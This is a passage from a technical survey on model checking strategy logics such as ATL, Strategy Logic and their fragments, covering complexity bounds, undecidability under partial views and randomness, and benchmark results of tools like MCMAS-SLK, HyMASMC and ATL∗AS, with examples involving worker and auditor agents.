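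Even for fixed k, the polynomial bound can include a very large constant factor. If conditions refer only to the current state, the number of candidate strategies is at most of the order of (p + c)^(k²) · mᵏ, for p basic facts, c logical connectives and m actions. With five facts, three connectives and three actions, this bound is about 3.6 billion for k = 3 and about 23 quadrillion for k = 4. The usual method goes through the candidates one by one, so Aruta, Malvone and colleagues instead have a language model propose a strategy and a checker verify it.

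NatATL limits the coalition to strategies that are short lists of rules, but lets the other agents do anything. A positive result therefore holds even against attackers with memory, which makes NatATL a safer restriction than memoryless SL for proving guarantees. A negative result shows only that no sufficiently short list of rules works. NatATL suits teams whose members follow short written policies.

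*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds an amount of a resource that each action uses and a budget that agents cannot refill, such as a drone's battery. Model checking remains in P if the limit on strategy size and the budget are both fixed, and is Δ₂ᵖ-complete if both are part of the input. The logic also allows goals that are true to a degree between 0 and 1.

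### The cheapest fragment for each requirement

In the next table, agents can use any strategy, and their strategies may differ. "Simple" means the goal has one temporal operator. The last two rows both concern the response requirement.

| Requirement | Cheapest fragment | Cost in the formula | Cost in the model, for a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team achieves its goal whatever outsiders do | ATL if the goal is simple, otherwise ATL* | polynomial for ATL, 2EXPTIME for ATL* | polynomial |
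| No agent gains by deviating alone | one-alternation SL | 2EXPTIME | polynomial |
| Nobody gains from collusion by up to k agents | one-alternation SL | 2EXPTIME, and the formula's length grows roughly as nᵏ for n agents | polynomial |
| The team can respond to whatever an outsider commits to | ATL if the goal is simple, otherwise ATL* | polynomial for ATL, 2EXPTIME for ATL* | polynomial |
| The same, while a second outsider remains free to act | SL[SG] if the goal is simple, otherwise SL[1G] | polynomial for SL[SG], 2EXPTIME for SL[1G] | polynomial |

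If several team members must share a strategy, SL[SG] replaces ATL and SL[1G] replaces ATL*, with the same complexity. The complexities listed are worst cases for each fragment, so a particular formula may be much easier to check. For the 2EXPTIME fragments, the degree of the polynomial in the last column can be very high.

### Which properties need many alternations?

Alternations require a lot of computation only in formulas that compare several goals or nest them. "I know that you know" specifications combine several goals with several alternations, but Chatterjee and colleagues describe them as a mental exercise and do not connect them with any application.

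Their definition of a dominated strategy leads to a more practical case. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and also succeeds in some case where the other fails. If no strategy guarantees the goal, an operator may at least want one that no alternative dominates. Treating the team as a single agent, we can write this as

∃x ∀x′ (∃z (ψ(x, z) ∧ ¬ψ(x′, z)) ∨ ∀z (ψ(x′, z) → ψ(x, z))).

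A strategy x passes this test if, for every alternative x′, either x succeeds against some outsider that x′ fails against, or x succeeds against every outsider that x′ succeeds against. In the original ledger, "always pause" fails because it never gets the work done. "Go at once and check ledger 1" passes, although it does not guarantee success. The formula for the test has two alternations, so the general upper bound is 3EXPTIME.

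Recovery requirements may need fewer alternations than they appear to. "At every point, the team can still bring the system back to a safe state" contains the complete sentence ⟨⟨team⟩⟩ F safe, which a checker can evaluate first and replace with a label. Checking takes more computation if the recovery strategy must be chosen in advance or if some agents must keep their old strategies.

None of the papers that define these fragments proposes a formula with several goals and several alternations for a deployed system. Čermák and colleagues and Belardinelli and colleagues discuss three applications, process scheduling, voting and an autonomous taxi, and each of their formulas for these has one goal.

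### Are fragments the right answer?

Čermák and colleagues think the non-elementary lower bound prevents any practical use of full SL on large systems, so they look for fragments that take less computation to check. Belardinelli and colleagues argue that SL[SG] offers a better balance than ATL because it can express more at the same worst-case complexity.

Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues object in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) that fragments reduce complexity "at the expense of expressiveness". They keep the full language and instead simplify the model by merging similar states. The checker can then return "undefined" when the simplified model does not settle the question. Four of the five authors also worked on SL[SG], so they evidently see a use for both approaches. Merging states makes large models easier to handle but does not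 remove the tower of exponentials.

Chatterjee and colleagues, who invented SL, have a different objection. In their 2026 note, they acknowledge that one alternation is enough to express Nash equilibria, but write that "it is not elegant to advocate a syntactic restriction" to get reasonable complexity. They believe there could be interesting logics between ATL* and SL that capture equilibria, and suggest looking at monadic second-order logic with added predicates, but they do not define such a logic.

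The limit on alternations burdens an operator less than this objection suggests, because the general algorithm for SL already needs less computation for formulas with one alternation. The operator can therefore write specifications in the full language, and only those with more alternations need more computation. SL[1G] and SL[SG] are more restrictive in practice. Their algorithms cannot process a formula that compares two goals, so an operator who wants to check both a guarantee and an equilibrium needs a second method. SL[EG] allows some combinations of goals with the same model-checking complexity as ATL*, but only under the timeline reading.

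## What if agents see only part of the system or act at random?

The decidability of SL model checking depends on the assumptions that a strategy can use the complete history of system states and that it always gives the same action for the same history. Language-model agents usually meet neither assumption, because each agent sees only its own inputs and samples its output.

### Observations and uniform strategies

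*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) describes partial views by adding observations to the model. An observation groups together the states that a strategy with that observation cannot tell apart. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and their states are in the same group at every step. A strategy is uniform if it gives the same action for all histories that look the same. In a formula, ∃xᵒ means there is a strategy x that is uniform for observation o.

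This definition gives agents perfect recall, since they can use everything they have observed so far. It also gives them a shared clock, since they always know how many steps have passed. They do not automatically remember their own actions, but the state can include the latest actions.

Suppose the outside agent in the ledger example writes first, so that "running" leads to "written to 1" or "written to 2", and only then do the worker and the auditor act. If the auditor can tell these two states apart, it can check the right ledger, and the coalition can guarantee "done". If they look the same to the auditor, its strategy is again just a list of checks, one per round. The outside agent can then always write to the ledger the auditor doesn't check, so the guarantee fails, just as it does when all three agents act at once. This is true even if the worker sees every write.

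Uniformity limits what a strategy can react to during a run, but in ∀z ∃yᵒ the choice of y may still depend on z, since z is quantified first. The response requirement therefore stays true even if the auditor cannot see the write, because for every z some fixed list of checks starts with the right ledger.

### Why two partial views make ATL undecidable

Deciding whether one player can force a win in a two-player reachability game takes polynomial time when that player sees everything. When the player has imperfect information, the problem is still decidable but EXPTIME-complete, according to a result by John Reif that Berthon and colleagues cite. It becomes undecidable when two teammates face an opponent and each teammate sees something that the other does not.

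Alur and colleagues announced this for ATL in 2002 on the basis of unpublished work by Yannakakis. Many later papers repeated it, but a full proof appeared only when Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, supplied one. They start from Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. For any given machine, Dima and Ţiplea build a finite system with three agents in which

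⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok

is true exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm for ATL would therefore also solve the halting problem.

A finite system can represent an endless tape by spreading it over many possible runs, each of which stores one cell or a separator between two cells. Agent 3 decides which run takes place by choosing when to leave a loop at the start. The longer the system runs, the more possible exit times there are, so the tape can keep growing.

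The loop alternates between two states. Agent 1 can recognise only one of them and agent 2 only the other, so two runs that leave the loop one step apart look identical to one of the agents. The runs therefore form a chain in which each run looks like one neighbour to agent 1 and like the other to agent 2.

Uniform strategies pass information along this chain. When the machine's read/write head moves one cell to the right, the following happens:

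| What the run stores | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| the cell with the head | Agent 1 has to play an action that names the move, or the system enters an error state. |
| the separator to its right | The run looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 plays the same action. Agent 2 then has to repeat it. |
| the next cell | The run looks the same to agent 2, so agent 2 plays the same action here too, and this cell receives the head. |

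When the machine moves left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, no action avoids the error state, so the coalition can keep "ok" true forever only by simulating a machine that never halts.

In SL, this formula has the form ∃x ∃y ∀z, with one alternation, one goal and one temporal operator. With full information, a checker can decide it in time proportional to the number of transitions. The proof of the non-elementary lower bound used a fixed two-state system and increasingly long formulas, but here the formula is fixed and the system encodes the machine. Simplifying the specification therefore does not help.

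Undecidability means no algorithm gives the right answer for every system, but a checker may still settle a particular one. For a safety goal such as G ok, it can try all the team's uniform strategies up to longer and longer time limits. If the team cannot guarantee the goal, this search will eventually prove it. The checker can also search for a strategy with finite memory that guarantees the goal. The checker may run forever if the team can succeed only with unlimited memory.

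Two faster tests can also help. If the team fails even when all its members see everything, it also fails when they see only part of the system. If a memoryless uniform strategy works, the guarantee holds. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) uses a more refined approximation. Its tool looks for parts of the model in which it can decide parts of the formula, and combines the results. This takes no more than the worst-case time for model checking ATL* with full information.

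### Agents ordered by what they see

Model checking becomes decidable again if the agents' views form a hierarchy. Berthon and colleagues call a model and a formula "hierarchical" if each strategy sees at least as much as the strategies quantified before it. For a team guarantee, the order of the team's own quantifiers does not matter, so it is enough that its members can be ranked by what they see. The outsiders come last, and we can assume they see everything. This assumption is cautious, because a guarantee against outsiders who see everything also holds against outsiders who see less.

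A chain of review can satisfy this condition. If a reviewer receives a live copy of everything the worker sees and does, and a supervisor receives a live copy of everything the reviewer sees and does, the three views are ordered. The condition fails in a common arrangement where an orchestrator gives separate tasks to two subagents, each with its own context. The orchestrator may see everything, but neither subagent sees what the other does, as in the undecidability proof.

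The order also matters when an agent's view changes. Berthon and colleagues give a hierarchical example, in which an agent gains access to higher security levels and then chooses a new strategy using the additional data. If a controller instead loses a sensor and has to continue with the others, the case is not hierarchical, because the controller's later strategy is based on less information than its earlier one.

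Each additional level of access can add an exponential to the worst case. When a strategy has a coarser view, the checker has to ensure that it gives the same action at all histories that look the same. The tree automaton then needs another conversion of the kind that makes quantifier alternation expensive. For a team guarantee, the bound of Berthon and colleagues depends on the number of different views:

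| Different views in the team | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2EXPTIME |
| 2 | 3EXPTIME |
| 3 | 4EXPTIME |

Ten agents that share all their observations count as one view. Under partial information, the complexity of model checking can therefore grow as a tower of exponentials without additional quantifier alternation.

Berthon and colleagues also show that whether a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies exists is decidable if the agents' views are ordered. Checking for deviations adds no difficulty, because a deviating agent's view does not matter. If everyone else follows a fixed deterministic strategy, the agent can produce any run available to it by following a preset sequence of actions, without observing anything. The same is true of a colluding group.

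### Public actions

Another way to make model checking decidable is to let every agent see every action. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017) do this in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, where agents can start with private information but can always tell afterwards which actions everyone took. Poker, auctions and systems in which agents read and write a shared database fit this description.

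Two histories that look the same to an agent then contain the same actions, so they can differ only in their starting state. If there are 50 possible starting states, an agent never has to consider more than 50 histories. In the Turing machine proof, the number of histories that agents 1 and 2 have to consider keeps growing because they do not see all of agent 3's choices.

Model checking ATL* with public actions is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as with full information, even when the logic includes operators for what agents know. *Verification of broadcasting multi-agent systems against an epistemic strategy logic* (2017) shows that the same problem for SL with knowledge operators is decidable but non-elementary.

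Negotiating agents would satisfy the condition if each had private instructions that never changed and a shared channel showed every message and tool call. A tool could return its result to a single agent if that result depended only on data fixed at the start and on public actions. Direct messages between two agents would break the condition, and so would a live website that people outside the channel can edit unseen.

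### Little or no memory

Model checking is also decidable if agents have no memory or a bounded amount of it. A memoryless uniform strategy is a table with one action for each group of states that look the same to the agent, so there are finitely many tables to try. The same holds for bounded memory once the checker adds the memory's contents to the state. According to Galimullin and colleagues, model checking ATL* with memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete, well below the 2EXPTIME needed for agents with full information and perfect recall. Restricting the team to natural strategies, which are short lists of rules, also bounds what it can do.

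A code reviewer that starts afresh for each change and sees only that change has no memory of earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes in files has memory bounded only by its storage. Even an agent without files can have far too much memory for this method, because a context window of 100,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has 10^500,000 possible contents. The problem is decidable in this case, but no checker can go through all the strategies.

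### Partial views as a comparison of runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare several runs of a system. One example is that two runs with the same public input must have the same public output, whatever secrets the system holds. SL can express which goals hold on which runs, but it cannot compare two runs step by step. *Hyper Strategy Logic* adds this ability in a language called HyperSL, which can express, for example, that no agent can reach its goal sooner by deviating.

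Requiring an agent to act only on what it sees is a hyperproperty, because it compares runs. A strategy is uniform if, on any two runs, the agent takes the same action for as long as the runs have looked the same to it. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) uses this to translate SL with imperfect information into HyperSL. The translation replaces "there is a uniform strategy x such that φ" with "there is a strategy x such that φ", and adds the uniformity of x to the formula as an explicit condition.

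They also translate in the other direction. To compare several runs, they place copies of the system side by side and let each strategy see only its own copy. Additional conditions ensure that a strategy used in several copies behaves the same way in each. Comparing two runs of the three-state ledger takes 9 states, and comparing ten takes 59,049. Both translations apply only to formulas in which no strategic statement is nested inside a temporal goal.

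Model checking is undecidable for both logics, so the translations do not provide an algorithm for all cases, but they let researchers try tools built for one logic on problems from the other. HyperSL also has a decidable fragment, HyperSL[SPE], in which each block of quantifiers determines its own run. This fragment contains SL[1G] and can express some secrecy requirements, for example that for every run, a team can steer a second run with different client data so that an outsider sees the same thing in both.

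The test for a uniform strategy uses the same strategy in two runs, which this fragment does not allow. The equivalence alone therefore does not make it possible to check teams whose members have separate views. Beutner and Finkbeiner leave open whether the decidable parts of HyperSL correspond to useful kinds of partial information.

### Auditors that toss a coin

In the original ledger, no deterministic strategy guarantees "done", but an auditor that chooses at random can do better. Suppose it checks ledger 1 with probability p, and the outside agent writes to ledger 1 with probability q. If the worker goes at once, the probability of success is

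pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 1/2, this equals 1/2 for every q. A biased auditor does worse, because the outside agent can always write to the ledger that the auditor checks less often. Waiting does not help either, because if the outside agent tosses a fair coin at every step, the check matches the write with probability 1/2 no matter when the worker goes. So no coalition strategy guarantees a probability above 1/2.

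It no longer matters which side commits to its strategy first, since each can limit the other to 1/2. This holds only if the outside agent doesn't know the result of the auditor's toss. If the agent can predict the auditor's samples, for instance because it knows the random seed, the coalition again has no guarantee.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that randomising does not help in two-player games where the players take turns and see everything. It can help if players take turns but see only part of the game. When the outside agent writes first and hides the write from the auditor, a coin toss again raises the guaranteed probability from 0 to 1/2.

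### Probabilistic Strategy Logic

Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, extend SL to strategies that choose actions at random and systems that respond at random. A formula can contain the probability of a temporal property and compare it with a number or another probability. For the ledger,

∃x ∃y ∀z P(F done) ≥ 1/2

is true when the worker follows x, the auditor y and the outside agent z, and it becomes false if "≥" is replaced by ">". The logic can also express Nash equilibria in which agents maximise their expected payoff. The probabilities have to come from the model, which for language-model agents is a problem of its own.

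With perfect recall, model checking this logic is undecidable, even if all agents see everything. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the existence of equilibria is undecidable for randomised strategies in games with simultaneous moves, although the formula for an equilibrium has only one quantifier alternation. Simple guarantees are easier to check. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) cites model-checking algorithms for a probabilistic version of ATL with full information. This version can express the probability with which a coalition can guarantee an outcome.

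Model checking is harder when randomness and partial views are combined than with either alone. The same paper cites a proof that model checking probabilistic ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable even for a single agent. Without probabilities, the proof by Dima and Ţiplea needed two teammates and an opponent.

Restricting agents to memoryless strategies makes the problem decidable again. There are infinitely many such strategies, because probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, but each one is a finite list of numbers. The checker can therefore replace "there is a strategy" with "there are numbers" and use a known algorithm to decide statements about real numbers. In the ledger, if the worker goes at once, the question becomes whether some p satisfies pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/2 for every q.

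This algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the system and triply exponential in the size of the formula, whereas for ordinary SL with a fixed formula, the time was polynomial in the size of the system. Narrower logics are easier to check. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) shows that probabilistic ATL with partial views and memoryless random strategies is in EXPTIME. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that a related logic for comparing random runs is undecidable when strategies have unlimited memory but decidable for any fixed bound on that memory.

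Probabilities can also measure how much a monitor would notice. In *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024) consider a sender whose message another agent may steal by copying it. A theft sometimes triggers a warning, and without one the sender cannot tell whether a theft occurred. The degree to which the sender can observe theft is the probability that a theft triggers the warning. If strategies are memoryless, model checking their logic is decidable in triply exponential space.

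### Which obstacle comes first?

A single alternation between strategy quantifiers can make model checking undecidable when agents see only part of the system or act at random, although the problem stays decidable when they see everything and act deterministically.

| Agents with perfect recall | Requirement | Alternations | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| see everything, deterministic | team guarantee or equilibrium | 1 | 2EXPTIME |
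| two teammates with separate partial views, deterministic | team guarantee | 1 | undecidable |
| see everything, act at random and simultaneously | equilibrium | 1 | undecidable |

An operator whose agents have separate contexts therefore faces undecidability before SL's non-elementary complexity matters, even when checking only the most basic requirement, that the team succeeds whatever outsiders do. Choosing a fragment of SL with lower complexity does not avoid this, because even ATL is expressive enough to make the problem undecidable.

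An operator can make verification easier by giving all team members the same live log, ranking them by access, making every action public or limiting their memory. Of these options, removing memory entirely gives the lowest worst-case complexity. If agents have perfect recall, the bound for checking what a team can guarantee stays at 2EXPTIME for any team size with a shared log or public actions, but each additional level of access can add an exponential. However, a shared log lets every agent see everything its teammates see, and the operator may have separated their contexts to prevent that.

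## How large a system have the tools checked?

In published tests with memoryless strategies, the tools tend to run out of space to store the strategies. When strategies can use the whole history, the length of the temporal goal limits the tools first, or the number of states does if the goal is short. Quantifier alternations have not been the main obstacle in these tests. However, none of the tools runs the general algorithm for SL with unlimited memory, so the tests do not directly measure its tower-of-exponentials growth.

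Several of the tools build on MCMAS, an open-source model checker from Imperial College London for ATL and for statements about what agents know. MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs of yes/no tests on the bits of a state that share identical parts, so a small diagram can describe a very large set. Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues (2014), in *MCMAS-SLK*, extended it to SL with memoryless strategies and knowledge operators. Čermák (2014), in *A Model Checker for Strategy Logic*, also describes a second extension, MCMAS-SL[1G], for the one-goal fragment with unlimited memory. He measured both on computers with 16 GB of memory:

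| Tool | Requirement | Largest case finished | Time | Memory | Next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS-SLK | cryptographers learn whether one of them paid for dinner, but not who | 18 cryptographers, 19.9 million states | 44 minutes | 3.6 GB | out of memory |
| MCMAS-SLK | two processes never hold a resource at once | 10 processes, 6,145 states | 222 seconds | 2.8 GB | not reported |
| MCMAS-SLK | a scheduler leaves no process waiting forever | 3 processes, 21 states | 117 seconds | 0.1 GB | out of memory |
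| MCMAS-SLK | the first player can win at Nim | 32 states | 24 minutes | 1.9 GB | out of memory |
| MCMAS-SLK | a cake-cutting protocol is fair in every equilibrium | 2 agents, cake of size 2 | not reported | not reported | out of memory at 29 states |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | two processes never hold a resource at once | 7 processes, 577 states | 2.4 hours | 1.5 GB | out of memory |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | a scheduler leaves no process waiting forever | 6 processes, 257 states | 23.9 hours | 2.7 GB | not reported |
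| MCMAS-SL[1G] | the first player can win at Nim | 400,000 states | 16.5 hours | 0.6 GB | unfinished after 48 hours |

The states in the table are reachable states, those the system can get to from its start. In this version of Nim, two players take turns removing one to three objects from a heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. In 2015, Čermák and colleagues estimated that MCMAS-SL[1G] can in practice handle about 100,000 reachable states for a formula of fixed size, roughly a tenth of what MCMAS can handle for ATL.

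### Storing memoryless strategies

MCMAS-SLK finished checking a dining cryptographers model with 19.9 million states but failed on a Nim model with 34. For each state, the tool stores which combinations of strategies make the formula true. Each strategy takes bits to record the action chosen in every situation the agent using it can distinguish. A cryptographer sees only a small part of the system and so needs few bits per strategy, whereas a Nim player sees the whole state and needs more bits with every additional state. Checking Nim took 10 seconds with 26 states and 24 minutes with 32.

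Partial views therefore make this tool faster, although they can make the problem undecidable when agents have perfect recall. The cryptographers' protocol is also unusually easy to check. Its goal has one temporal operator, and the state changes only at the first step, so most of the 19.9 million states are different outcomes of the coin tosses.

### Formulas with several alternations

The cake-cutting formula requires a protocol that has at least one Nash equilibrium and gives the agents equal shares in every equilibrium. It has two quantifier alternations: there is a protocol such that, for all strategies of the agents, either the shares are equal or some agent can gain by deviating. For two agents and a cake of size 2, MCMAS-SLK found both a protocol and an equilibrium. For a cake of size 3, the system has 29 reachable states, but the tool needed 105 bits to describe a state together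 with its strategies. Single BDDs reached about a billion nodes, which takes 32 GB of memory.

Quantifier alternations probably did not cause the failures. The formulas for Nim and the scheduler each have one alternation, and checking failed at 34 states for Nim and 49 for the scheduler. In the cake-cutting test, 54 of the 105 bits described only the protocol.

Tests of HyMASMC, a 2024 prototype checker for HyperSL, provide better evidence about alternations. HyMASMC handles only the decidable fragment HyperSL[SPE]. One test used random planning problems in which a robot had to reach its goal despite an adversary, and at least as fast as on any other run of the system. The formula starts with ∃x ∀y ∃z ∀a ∀b ∀c, so it has three alternations. HyMASMC solved problems with 110 states in 105 seconds on average, and the time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. At 120 states, it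 exceeded the two-minute limit.

HyMASMC also checked random formulas that compare up to four runs. The upper bound for four runs is a tower of eight exponentials, yet the average time was at most 33 seconds on eight of the nine models tested. The ninth model has about 15,000 states and was too large for the tool even with simpler formulas. Random formulas may be easier than the ones an operator would write, but these results show that a particular check need not be slow even when the worst-case bound is high.

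Two runs cannot share a strategy in HyperSL[SPE], so HyMASMC cannot check the usual formula for a Nash equilibrium. The 2014 results are still the most informative discussed here for that formula.

### The temporal goal

Two tests of MCMAS-SL[1G] used the same scheduler, with six processes and 257 states. Checking that two processes never hold the resource at once took 14 minutes. Checking that the scheduler can keep every process from waiting forever took almost 24 hours, about 105 times as long. Nim with 400,000 states took less time than this second check. The two scheduler formulas also differ in their first quantifier, but quantifier alternations add little work in the SL[1G] fragment.

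In the longer test, translating the temporal goal into automata took almost no time, and solving the parity game took 91% of the total time. But the automata determine the size of the game, because it has to cover every combination of the six automata's states.

Newer tools are much faster. In 2024, HyMASMC checked the scheduler with five processes in 332 seconds, while MCMAS-SL[1G] exceeded a one-hour limit on the same test. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL∗AS*, report that their ATL* checker took 21 seconds for six processes, while MCMAS-SL[1G] took 60,851 seconds. They attribute the speedup to a faster algorithm for parity games and a translation that produces smaller automata.

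The formulas in this last comparison may not be equivalent, however. The one given for ATL∗AS is

⋀ᵢ ⟨⟨process i⟩⟩ G (waitingᵢ → F ¬waitingᵢ).

The new formula requires each process to be able to end its own waiting. In the 2014 model, a process can do this by withdrawing its request, whatever the scheduler does. The original formula is harder to satisfy because it requires a single scheduler strategy that works for all processes. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from the new formula being easier to check.

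Another test of ATL∗AS shows the effect of the goal more directly. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli kept a model of about 1,000 states and made the goal longer:

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (F p₁ ∧ X (F p₂ ∧ X (F p₃ ∧ …))).

Running time grew linearly up to 11 facts and exponentially from 12 onward. At 19 facts, all three translation programs ran out of resources, although the model was small. This test used finite runs, which need simpler automata. For infinite runs, ATL∗AS was often slower by several orders of magnitude.

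Few requirements need 19 nested steps, but a goal with one clause per agent, such as the one for the scheduler, gets longer as the team grows.

### The number of states

With a short goal, ATL∗AS can check far larger models. It took less than an hour and a half to check, again with finite runs, whether a coalition can bring a counter to its maximum in a system with over 3 million states. A version of the tool that lists the states one by one instead of using BDDs took over 27 hours for almost 500,000 states.

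A few agents are enough to exceed these sizes. If each agent has 20 local states, the number of joint states can be as high as:

| Agents | Joint states |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 64 million |
| 10 | 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion |

Five such agents produce about as many states as the largest ATL∗AS test. Running time in the ATL∗AS tests grew roughly with the square of the number of states. If that continued, ten agents would take on the order of a billion years. A running time that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of agents, because each added agent multiplies the number of states.

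The number of transitions can grow even faster than the number of states. In the scheduler model, going from eight processes to nine increases the states from 1,281 to 2,817 and the transitions from 1.2 million to 5.9 million.

Complexity results usually measure the model by its full list of states and transitions. The input to a tool such as MCMAS is much shorter, because it describes the system with variables and rules. With n yes/no variables, a description of modest length can define 2ⁿ states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, measure complexity by the length of this description instead:

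| Logic | Full list of states | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL with full information | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL with partial views and memoryless strategies | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |
| SL with knowledge, partial views and memoryless strategies | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

P^NEXP allows polynomial time plus a subroutine for problems in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "some choice works" and "every choice works". The result for ATL with full information is older, and He and colleagues proved the results for short descriptions in the other two rows. These results weaken the usual argument that ATL takes little computation to check, which holds only if somebody has already written out all the states.

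Many combinations of local states may never occur. The model with 18 cryptographers has about 4 × 10²⁵ possible states, of which 19.9 million are reachable. The scheduler with ten processes has 121 million possible states, of which only 6,145 are reachable. A strict protocol keeps the number of reachable states low because it limits what each agent can do while the others are in a given state. Agents that work independently can reach most combinations.

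### Merging similar states

In 2023, Belardinelli and colleagues proposed a three-valued abstraction that shrinks the model before the tool checks it. The user decides which states count as similar, and the tool merges each group of similar states into one abstract state. A basic fact is true in the abstract state if it is true in every state of the group, false if it is false in every one, and undefined otherwise.

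The tool then computes two approximations of what the agents can do:

- **Must transitions** under-approximate it. A joint action has a must transition from group M to group N if it leads from every state in M to some state in N.
- **May transitions** over-approximate it. Here, it is enough that the action leads from at least one state in M to some state in N.

The must actions are a set of actions that have a must transition from every group, however the agents combine them. All actions count as may actions.

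To show that a formula is true, the tool lets "there exists" strategies use only must actions and "for all" strategies use any may action. The goal has to hold on every run that the may transitions allow. To show that the formula is false, the tool swaps the two kinds of actions, and the goal has to fail on some run made of must transitions. If neither attempt succeeds, the tool returns "undefined". Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every "true" or "false" also holds for the original model, so a user can rely on either answer.

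Suppose we merge the states "done" and "missed" in the original ledger into a single state, "finished", where the facts "done" and "missed" are both undefined. The worker and the auditor can still guarantee "never missed", because the worker can pause forever, which keeps the system from reaching "finished". But whether they can guarantee "eventually done" becomes undefined, although it is false in the original model.

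Merging "running" with "missed" causes a different problem. If the worker goes and the auditor checks the right ledger, "running" leads to "done", but "missed" leads back to itself, so the merged state has two may transitions for this joint action and no must transition.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested the method on the scheduler, with the requirement that two processes never hold the resource at once. An expert chose to merge all states in which at least one process is waiting:

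| Processes | Original states | Merged states | Time to merge | Time to check with MCMAS-SLK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 0.03 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 9 | 1.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 9 | 2,817 | 12 | 1,087 seconds | 27 seconds |

Without merging, the 2023 tests took 48 minutes for three processes and more than three hours for four. But in 2014, Čermák checked the same requirement for nine processes in 37 seconds using MCMAS-SLK, also without merging, so these results do not show that merging was necessary for this scheduler. The 2023 tests may have been slow because of the way the tool translates its models for MCMAS.

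The tool also has to build the full model before it can merge anything. With ten processes, the full model no longer fitted into 16 GB of memory, although the merged model would probably have had only about 13 states. The limit was therefore the number of states and transitions. The formula could not have been the limit, because all its quantifiers are "for all".

The same merged scheduler gave a definite answer for 83% of 10,000 random formulas and "undefined" for the other 17%. These percentages depend on the formulas and on how well the expert chose the groups, so they could be quite different for another system. If the answer is "undefined", a user can try smaller groups, which makes the model larger again.

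The method covers all of SL in theory, but the tool accepts only formulas that bind each agent to a strategy once. So it cannot check the Nash equilibrium formula, which binds each agent more than once.

### Attack and defence scenarios

The most realistic of these tests is an October 2025 cybersecurity scenario for ATL∗AS. One attacker tries to take over five servers, which two defenders protect with a shared budget. The attacker can scan a server, exploit a weakness and gain administrator rights. The defenders can monitor a server, remove malicious processes or restore the system. ATL∗AS checked whether the attacker can guarantee that server 1 ends up compromised, and finished in under an hour even for models with over a million states.

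The tool also found the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that server 1 is not compromised at the end of a ten-step attack. The answer depended on how they turn evidence into suspicion:

| Rule for suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|
| proportional to the weighted evidence | 10 |
| maximum suspicion at any critical sign | 12 |
| fixed thresholds for the weighted evidence | 14 |
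| number of different kinds of evidence | 14 |

Real defenders see only part of what the attacker does, but ATL* assumes that everyone sees everything. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli approximate partial views by allowing each defender only the actions that fit its current suspicion. The defender's strategy can still use the attacker's hidden position to choose among those actions, so the budgets in the table could be too low for defenders who must rely on their own observations.

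VITAMIN, another open-source checker, can handle strategies written as short lists of rules. In 2025, Aruta and colleagues used it for their logic with action costs. In one scenario, a drone carries an object to safety while a hostile drone pursues it. They ran about 1,000 performance tests and reported average times for three agents and strategies of at most five symbols. Checking took longer with more agents or a higher limit on strategy length, but changing the resource budget made little difference.

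For strategies that use the history, the search went only five steps ahead to keep the running time down, so it could miss failures that happen later. When strategies can have five symbols, the proof guarantees a correct answer at a search depth of at least 2⁵⁰ times the number of states.

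## Can given strategies, proofs or AI search avoid the worst case?

A model checker for SL has to decide whether suitable strategies exist, and there are infinitely many candidates. An operator who has already written the team's policies only needs to know whether those policies work, which is usually much easier to decide. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017), in *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, separate these problems for equilibria. E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some Nash equilibrium has a given temporal property, and NE-Membership is that of deciding whether a particular list of strategies is an equilibrium.

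### Checking strategies that the operator supplies

A checker can read a strategy only if it has a finite description. Gutierrez and colleagues use finite-state machines. Each machine has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state, a rule that updates the memory after each step, and a rule that gives an action for each memory state. If agents see everything and have goals in temporal logic, a finite-state machine can achieve any goal that some strategy can achieve.

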